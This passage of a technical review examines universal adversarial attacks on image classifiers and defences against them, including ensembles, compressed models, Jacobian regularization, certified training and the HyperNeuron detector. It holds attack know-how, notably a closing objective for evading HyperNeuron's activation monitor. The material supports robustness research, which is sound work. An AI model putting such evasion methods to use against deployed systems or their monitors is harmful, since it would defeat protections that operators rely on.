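Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, got almost the opposite result with a similar idea. They used stronger smoothing that preserves edges, and filled irregular cells with random pieces of the same image to destroy shape. A ResNet-101 classified 85% of the shuffled images correctly but only 33% of the smoothed ones. Over 43 classifiers, their measure agreed closely with the older conflict test. The two studies used different networks and procedures, so they don't directly contradict each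 other, but the result clearly depends a great deal on how one removes a cue.

Co and colleagues at Imperial College London compared networks trained on different images, and each network's own pattern defeated it, whatever cue it had been using. The finding that training on Stylized-ImageNet does not stop white-box universal attacks is therefore secure. The broader claim that reliance on shape does not help is less certain, because stylizing an image disturbs several local cues at once.

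Researchers have also tested whether networks that process images more as people do are harder to attack. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared 118 models on 106 benchmarks of similarity to brain recordings, similarity to human behaviour, and performance on engineering tasks. Average similarity predicted robustness only weakly, with brain scores explaining at most 13% of the variation and behaviour scores about 7%. Some individual benchmarks predicted it much better, including tests of whether a model classifies images by shape when shape and texture conflict.

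That seems to favour shape, but the attacks were input-specific and far smaller, with limits of 0.25 to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. It is also unclear whether shape bias causes robustness. Heinert and colleagues cite earlier evidence that adversarial training makes convolutional networks more shape-biased, so a robust model may prefer shape because of the training that made it robust. Co and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing networks trained on deliberately altered images. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization* (Gavrikov, 2024) found that no single bias, including the one between texture and shape, tracked performance across a wide set of tests on 48 models.

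### Letting the networks vote

A pattern made for one network often works less well on another, so Co and colleagues combined the ImageNet, stylized-only and mixed networks by hard and soft voting. Hard voting gives the label that most of the networks choose. Soft voting averages the networks' probabilities and gives the label with the highest average.

The table shows accuracy in per cent at the same perturbation limit of 10 out of 255. The last column is derived from the transfer rates above and excludes the pattern made for the network being tested.

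| Model | No attack | Worst pattern tested | Worst pattern made for another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 7.50 | 13.1 |
| Stylized only | 60.18 | 7.65 | 30.0 |
| Mixed | 74.59 | 8.33 | 30.1 |
| Hard vote | 73.24 | 17.25 | – |
| Soft vote | 76.02 | 20.37 | – |

Soft voting barely reduces clean accuracy and raises worst-case accuracy to 20.37%, about 12 points above the best single network. But the comparison favours soft voting, because each single network faced a pattern optimized against it, whereas the group faced only patterns made for individual networks. A white-box attacker could apply the same gradient steps to the averaged probabilities and attack all three networks together. Co and colleagues did not try this, so 20.37% is an upper bound on the group's true worst-case accuracy, and the size of the gap is unknown.

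The gain looks even smaller beside the last column, where the mixed network alone keeps about 30% accuracy against patterns made for a different network. This isn't an equal test either, because the patterns used against the vote included some made for its own members, but it shows how much accuracy depends on which network the attacker's pattern was made for.

The conference paper describes the vote as "greatly improving" robustness to universal attacks. In his thesis a year later, Co called it a "marginal improvement", which is more accurate because the system still gets four out of five images wrong. He and other colleagues later tried ensembles again, with members trained to be less sensitive to their inputs.

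### Compressed networks

Transfer also matters because developers often shrink a network before putting it on a phone or a camera. An attacker who extracts the small version from a device might use it to attack the full version online. Matachana, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020), which they presented at an AAAI workshop in 2021.

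They compared ten versions of ResNet-18 on each of two sets of 32-by-32-pixel images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of digits from house numbers. Pruning removes parts of a network that contribute little, either during training or afterwards. Quantization stores the network's numbers with fewer bits. Some versions also trained on altered images: mixup blends pairs of images, and cutout blanks out a square. Clean accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

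| Version | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 94.02 | 97.26 |
| Pruned during training | 79.51 | 96.81 |
| The same, with mixup | 86.09 | 96.82 |
| The same, with cutout | 83.54 | 97.11 |
| Pruned after training (three versions) | 91.65 to 94.09 | 93.61 to 94.14 |
| Quantized to 2, 3 or 4 bits | 90.47 to 92.57 | 94.99 to 95.46 |

Most compressed networks were about as vulnerable to patterns made for them as the full network was to its own. The quantized networks on CIFAR-10 were fooled less often by their own patterns, with universal evasion rates of only 54% to 63% at a limit of 10 out of 255, but Matachana and colleagues found that patterns made for the full and pruned networks reached 67% or more against them.

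A pattern made for a network should fool it at least as often as one made for another network. When it does worse, the attacker's search has probably failed. Quantization can smooth out the gradients that the search follows, which makes the search less effective without making the network harder to fool. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it is a good reason to test any defence with transferred patterns as well as white-box ones.

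On CIFAR-10, patterns made for the network pruned during training were only about half as harmful to the full network, and the pruned network resisted patterns from the other versions. It had also lost over 14 points of clean accuracy, which complicates the comparison. The SVHN result is more convincing because the pruned network resisted transferred patterns there too while losing less than half a point. With mixup or cutout added, patterns made for the pruned SVHN networks also failed to work on the others. Matachana and colleagues think that pruning during training leads the network to learn different features, whereas pruning afterwards leaves the learned features largely intact.

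The benefit is less consistent against attacks that aim at a chosen label. On CIFAR-10, pruning during training with either mixup or cutout made all ten labels harder to force. On SVHN, pruning alone or with cutout made the network slightly easier to attack this way. Matachana and colleagues point out that the square cutout blanks may hide the whole digit, so cutout can help on one dataset and hurt on another.

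They suggest that a company could install differently compressed versions on different devices, so that a single pattern would not defeat them all. This would make an attack harder, but in these experiments, as in the voting test, every pattern came from one network. Neither tested a pattern optimized against several networks at once, which an attacker could make after buying several of the devices.

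## Defences that reduce sensitivity or detect the attack

The standard defence against a known attack is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images. In the procedural noise paper, Co and colleagues argued that these images represent only a small part of what an attacker might try, and that training against every attack would take too much computation on a task the size of ImageNet. Their noise also fooled a network defended by ensemble adversarial training.

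*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) shows that training a network against one type of perturbation can leave it vulnerable to another. A CIFAR-10 network trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) kept 84.0% accuracy against those perturbations, but only 7.6% against perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel. Adding a penalty based on random noise raised accuracy against the second type to 16.9%.

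Co and colleagues looked for defences that make a network less sensitive to small changes in general. They started with a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbours, removing fine detail but keeping most edges. They retrained Inception v3 with the filter in front of it and attacked it with 1,000 Gabor noise patterns and 1,000 Perlin noise patterns, at perturbation limits of 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. The mean and median universal evasion rates fell by 7.2 to 10.8 percentage points for Gabor noise and by 13.2 to 16.9 points for Perlin noise.

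That is a reasonable reduction for such a simple step, but most of the problem remains. At a limit of 16, the median Perlin pattern had a rate of 57.7% against the undefended network, so even the largest reduction leaves the rate above 40%. The patterns were also random, and an attacker who knew about the filter could search for coarser ones that pass through it.

The 2019 paper listed Jacobian regularization as one of its next steps, and Co, Martinez Rego and Lupu studied it in 2021. The group describes it on its research page as more systematic than adversarial training, which can fix only the weaknesses that its examples cover.

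### From one Jacobian to many

A network that sorts 784-pixel images into ten categories turns 784 numbers into ten scores. Its Jacobian at an image x, written J(x), is a matrix of 10 by 784 derivatives, each giving the rate at which one score changes with one pixel. For a small perturbation δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

An input-specific attacker looks for a δ that J(x) turns into a large change in the scores. A universal attacker needs the same δ to work on many images, each with its own Jacobian. Co and colleagues therefore stack the Jacobians of N images into one tall matrix, J_N, so that J_Nδ lists the changes in every score of every image. The length of that list has a ceiling:

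‖J_Nδ‖₂ ≤ ‖J_N‖_F · ‖δ‖₂

Here ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean length and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. If training makes J_N small, no small perturbation can change the scores much, including kinds not yet invented.

The published proof goes wrong in the next step. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and stacking matrices doesn't mix their entries, so

‖J_N‖²_F = ‖J(x₁)‖²_F + … + ‖J(x_N)‖²_F

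exactly. Co and colleagues add cross terms that combine the Jacobians of different images, and these do not belong there. Their upper bound still holds, but their condition for equality fails. The training method is unaffected, because the penalty reduces the sum on the right. The mistake matters for the explanation of why one network is more open to universal attacks than another.

Suppose a network has two input pixels and one output score. If two images have Jacobians (1, 0) and (0, 1), the score is sensitive to a different pixel for each image. If both Jacobians are (1, 0), the score is sensitive only to the first pixel for both images. The squared Frobenius norm of the stacked Jacobians is 2 in both cases. In the first case, a perturbation of length 1 produces a total squared change in score of 1 across the two images, however the attacker divides it between the pixels. In the second,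 the attacker can produce a total of 2 by putting the whole perturbation into the first pixel.

The spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector, captures this difference. The Frobenius norm is only an upper bound on it. Co and colleagues are right that a universal attacker benefits when Jacobians align, and they measured how similar the Jacobians of different images are. The penalty, however, shrinks each Jacobian without accounting for alignment.

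The bound also fits the attacks poorly because it depends on a perturbation's Euclidean length, while the attacks limit the change to each pixel. On a 0 to 1 scale, a pattern that changes all 784 pixels by 0.15 has a length of 4.2. The same limit allows a length of about 58 on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so the bound becomes much weaker as images grow. A change in the scores also does not always change the label, which depends on the gap between the top two scores. Halving all of a network's scores would halve its Jacobian but leave it just as easy to fool. The ordinary training loss discourages this because it falls as the correct label's lead grows.

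### Making the penalty affordable

Other researchers had already used the penalty against input-specific attacks. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) adds it in a second phase of training, once the network is accurate. This improved resistance to three such attacks in tests on MNIST handwritten digits and two sets of small colour images.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, worked out how to compute it quickly. Training minimizes

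L_train + (λ/2) · (1/B) Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖²_F

where L_train is the usual loss, B is the number of images in a batch and λ sets the weight of the penalty. An exact calculation needs a separate backward pass through the network for every category, which means 1,000 passes on ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues replaced it with an estimate:

‖J‖²_F = C · E[‖vJ‖²]

C is the number of categories, v is a random direction of length one in the space of scores, and E is the average over all directions. A single direction gives a rough estimate for one image, but the errors largely cancel over a batch of 100. With this estimate, training on MNIST took about 1.3 times the usual computation, and the largest increase they observed was about twofold, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With λ at 0.01, the norm of the Jacobian on MNIST fell from 32.9 to 1.1 while accuracy stayed at about 99%.

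### Tests on digits and clothes

Co and colleagues then tested the penalty against universal attacks, with λ set to 0.05. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes instead of digits.

They mainly compared against universal adversarial training. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) describes this method as alternating between improving the network's weights and updating one shared perturbation. This trains the network against the kind of attack it will face.

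On MNIST, untargeted perturbations had a universal evasion rate of 85.88% against the ordinary network. The rate was 27.49% after universal adversarial training and 20.47% with the Jacobian penalty, which left the error on clean digits unchanged. LeNet normally misclassifies only 1% or 2% of clean digits, so the attack causes nearly all of the remaining 20%. The penalty did better than universal adversarial training against both untargeted and targeted attacks on MNIST, and against untargeted attacks on Fashion-MNIST. Universal adversarial training did better against targeted attacks on Fashion-MNIST.

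The result is impressive because the penalty never uses an attacked image. But LeNet is very different from the networks that Perlin noise fooled. ResNet-50 takes 192 times as many input values per image and chooses between 1,000 categories instead of ten. These experiments don't measure how well the penalty would protect such a network.

### Adding ensembles

Too much regularization harms accuracy, but ensembles of networks usually classify better than single networks. In the 2022 follow-up, Co and colleagues trained each network in an ensemble with the Jacobian penalty and averaged the networks' outputs.

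They support the idea with a theorem. The Jacobian of an average of M networks is the average of their Jacobians. If every entry of every Jacobian is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared norm for an equal-weight average is

CD · (σ²/M + μ²)

where C is the number of scores and D the number of input values. Adding members shrinks the first term because their differences cancel. The second term stays, however many members there are.

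The assumption that the ensemble members' Jacobians are independent is doubtful. The members learn the same task from much the same images, and perturbations often transfer between networks, which suggests that their Jacobians share harmful directions that averaging does not cancel. Without independence, the only guarantee is that the norm of the averaged Jacobian is no larger than the average of the members' norms.

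Besides soft voting, the experiments used bagging, which trains each member of the ensemble on a different random sample of the data, and snapshot ensembles, which save several versions of a network during one training run. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Accuracy under attack is averaged over four limits from 0.10 to 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. Each row shows the model of its type with the highest average of clean and attacked accuracy.

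| Model | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 31.9 | 90.8 | 12.1 |
| Ensemble only | 98.1 | 42.8 | 91.2 | 12.7 |
| Penalty only | 98.4 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 31.2 |
| Ensemble with penalty | 97.8 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 43.2 |

Combining the ensemble with the penalty clearly works better under attack than using either alone. The ensemble alone hardly helps on Fashion-MNIST, as one might expect from the earlier vote between texture and shape networks.

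But on Fashion-MNIST, the penalty alone lowers clean accuracy by nearly 12 points, and the combination lowers it by about 7. Co and colleagues conclude that it is possible "to get the best of both worlds", and Co writes in his thesis abstract that the combination does not degrade predictive performance. That is roughly true for MNIST but wrong for Fashion-MNIST. Part of the loss comes from the selection rule, which gives clean and attacked accuracy equal weight and so favours models that trade one for the other.

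Giving clean and attacked images equal weight suits a service that receives equal numbers of each. If all errors are equally serious, the combined model on MNIST gives more correct answers than the ordinary network once about 2.5% of images carry a perturbation. On Fashion-MNIST, the share must exceed 18%. A defender who expects few attacks might reasonably keep the ordinary network, unless errors caused by attacks are much more serious than ordinary ones.

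### Larger tests and guarantees

Universal adversarial training has a longer record on large images than Jacobian regularization. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) cites its use on ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues report that Jacobian regularization can also run at that scale, but this does not show that it resists universal attacks.

In *DREG*, Martnishn (2026) studied a related penalty on the sensitivity of each layer instead of the whole network, running 960 experiments on images, text, tables and heart signals. Average accuracy rose from 77.39% to 77.61% on clean data and from 74.42% to 75.19% on "messy" data, which included sets with noisy labels or inputs. The networks were small and fully connected, and Martnishn warns against extending the findings to adversarial perturbations.

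Certified training aims to produce a network whose predictions can be proved not to change under any perturbation within a set limit. In its simplest form, the defender calculates a lower and upper bound for each value in each layer that hold for every permitted version of an image. If the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, no permitted perturbation can change the label. The calculation overestimates how much a perturbation can change the scores, and training a network to meet this condition usually greatly reduces its accuracy on unperturbed images.

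Xu and Singh adapted this to universal attacks. For each image in a batch, they find a harmful perturbation, add it to the other images, and train the network to classify those correctly across a small range of values around the result. They leave out the image's own perturbation, because a pattern that harms only one image is hardly universal. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 out of 255, the results in per cent were:

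| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial training | 94.28 | 0.87 |
| SABR, certified training for input-specific attacks | 52.38 | 41.57 |
| Xu and Singh | 63.12 | 39.88 |

The verifier could prove that attacks fail on only 0.87% of images, but attacks do not necessarily succeed on the rest. The main gain over SABR is nearly 11 points of clean accuracy, in exchange for slightly lower certified accuracy.

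The verifier checks five images at a time and lets the attacker use a new pattern for each group. The average accuracy over these groups is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under any single pattern applied to the whole test set. On MNIST, that bound is 95.61% at a limit of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, while the best Jacobian ensemble averaged 82.8% against actual attacks at smaller limits. Xu and Singh's method looks like the stronger defence on digits, though the training is not the only difference, because they used a seven-layer network instead of LeNet.

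The guarantees weaken quickly on harder images. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Xu and Singh reached 35.62% clean and 26.27% certified accuracy at a perturbation limit of 1/255. Certified training is still a technique for small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also uses a seven-layer network and the same three datasets.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) obtains certificates for full ImageNet by adding random noise to the input, though "universal" in the title does not refer to universal perturbations. A certificate against input-specific attacks also covers universal ones of the same size, since an input-specific attacker can use the same pattern every time. But universal perturbations can be larger than the sizes certified. The paper's MNIST comparison stops at a Euclidean length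 of 2.25, where the earlier methods it lists certify at most 25% of digits. A universal pattern with a per-pixel limit of 0.15 can be nearly twice as long.

### Detecting attacks inside the network

A defender can also leave the network unchanged and try to detect attacked images. Muñoz-González co-wrote the paper on HyperNeuron, a detector that relies on the unusually strong activity that a universal pattern causes in the network's hidden layers. The pattern has to cause this activity to override the content of many different images.

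Co and colleagues built the detector for ResNet-50. The output of a hidden layer consists of many channels, each a grid of numbers, and HyperNeuron reduces every grid to its mean or its standard deviation. The reduction is necessary because the full output of one layer for 100 images can fill 22 gigabytes, compared with 0.6 megabytes for the summaries. The defender first runs 50,000 clean training images through the network and records the average μ and standard deviation σ of each channel's summary A. For a new image, the detector calculates a z-score for each channel,

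z = (A − μ)/σ

which says how many standard deviations the channel is above or below its usual level. It then averages the highest z-scores and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold. The defender chooses the threshold by deciding what share of clean images to flag by mistake, which was 5% per layer in the main tests.

Faint patterns over the whole image, which Co and colleagues call masks, were easiest to detect from the means in a middle layer. Patches, which change a small area without a tight limit on how much each pixel changes, were easiest to detect from the standard deviations in the last block. The combined detector flags an image if either layer's score exceeds its threshold.

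The more harmful patterns were generally easier to detect. A white-box mask with a limit of 8 out of 255 had a universal evasion rate of 83.51%, and the detector ranked an attacked image above a clean one 95% of the time. In the table, an attack succeeds if the network misclassifies the image and the detector does not flag it. The clean column shows how many images pass the detector and receive the right label. All figures are percentages.

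| Defence | Mask success | Patch success | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.27 | 88.65 | 76.13 |
| HyperNeuron | 13.52 | 11.06 | 72.91 |
| Selective feature regeneration | 29.77 | 38.41 | 75.47 |
| Adversarial training | 48.72 | 78.88 | 53.83 |

This comparison favours the detector, HyperNeuron, because it only has to reject an attacked image, while the other defences have to classify it. Selective feature regeneration, which tries to repair the network's disturbed features, correctly labels about 70% of masked images. HyperNeuron rejects most of these images, so an attacker can still stop the service from answering. Adversarial training did better against masks than it appears to in the table. Its 48.72% is close to that network's 46.17% error on clean images, so the masks added few errors. However, the training had made the network much less accurate, and it remained vulnerable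 to patches.

Perlin noise was one of the masks, with parameters chosen by Bayesian optimization. Detection rates were high for all the masks, although the 13.52% is an average, not a figure for Perlin noise alone. Against selective feature regeneration, Perlin noise succeeded more often than white-box patterns, which suggests that this defence works less well against unfamiliar attacks.

Monitoring both layers adds 0.86 milliseconds per image in batches of 64, raising the total from 1.18 to 2.04 milliseconds. HyperNeuron therefore adds 0.055 seconds per batch, while SentiNet, an earlier patch detector, takes about two seconds on similar hardware. SentiNet caught 98.5% of patches in a similar test, against HyperNeuron's 94.9%, though on a different network. False alarms may be a bigger practical obstacle than speed. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a service that handles a million clean images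 a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them.

HyperNeuron did best on a narrower task, detecting attacks on ad blockers that look for advertisements in a screenshot of the web page. A website can fool these blockers by covering its pages with a faint repeating pattern. On 225 screenshots, a pattern with a limit of 1 out of 255 halved the number of ads that one such blocker found. HyperNeuron separated attacked pages from clean ones almost perfectly.

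Those attackers did not try to avoid detection. Co and colleagues also tested one who knows how HyperNeuron works and adjusts δ to increase

Σᵢ [L(xᵢ + δ) − ReLU(M(xᵢ + δ) − μ)]

The first term rewards errors. M is the channel means in the monitored layer, and ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the second term penalizes only activity above the clean baseline. On average, this attack recovered 53% of the success that ordinary white-box patterns have on an undefended network. Without a detector, the new patterns were less harmful than ordinary ones, which means the attacker had to give up some strength to avoid detection.

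The defender monitored only the middle layer in this test, and monitoring a second layer might have made evasion harder. But the attacker also used a fixed balance between causing errors and avoiding detection, and suppressed all above-average activity instead of the highest z-scores, which trigger the alarm. A better-tuned attack could recover more than 53%.
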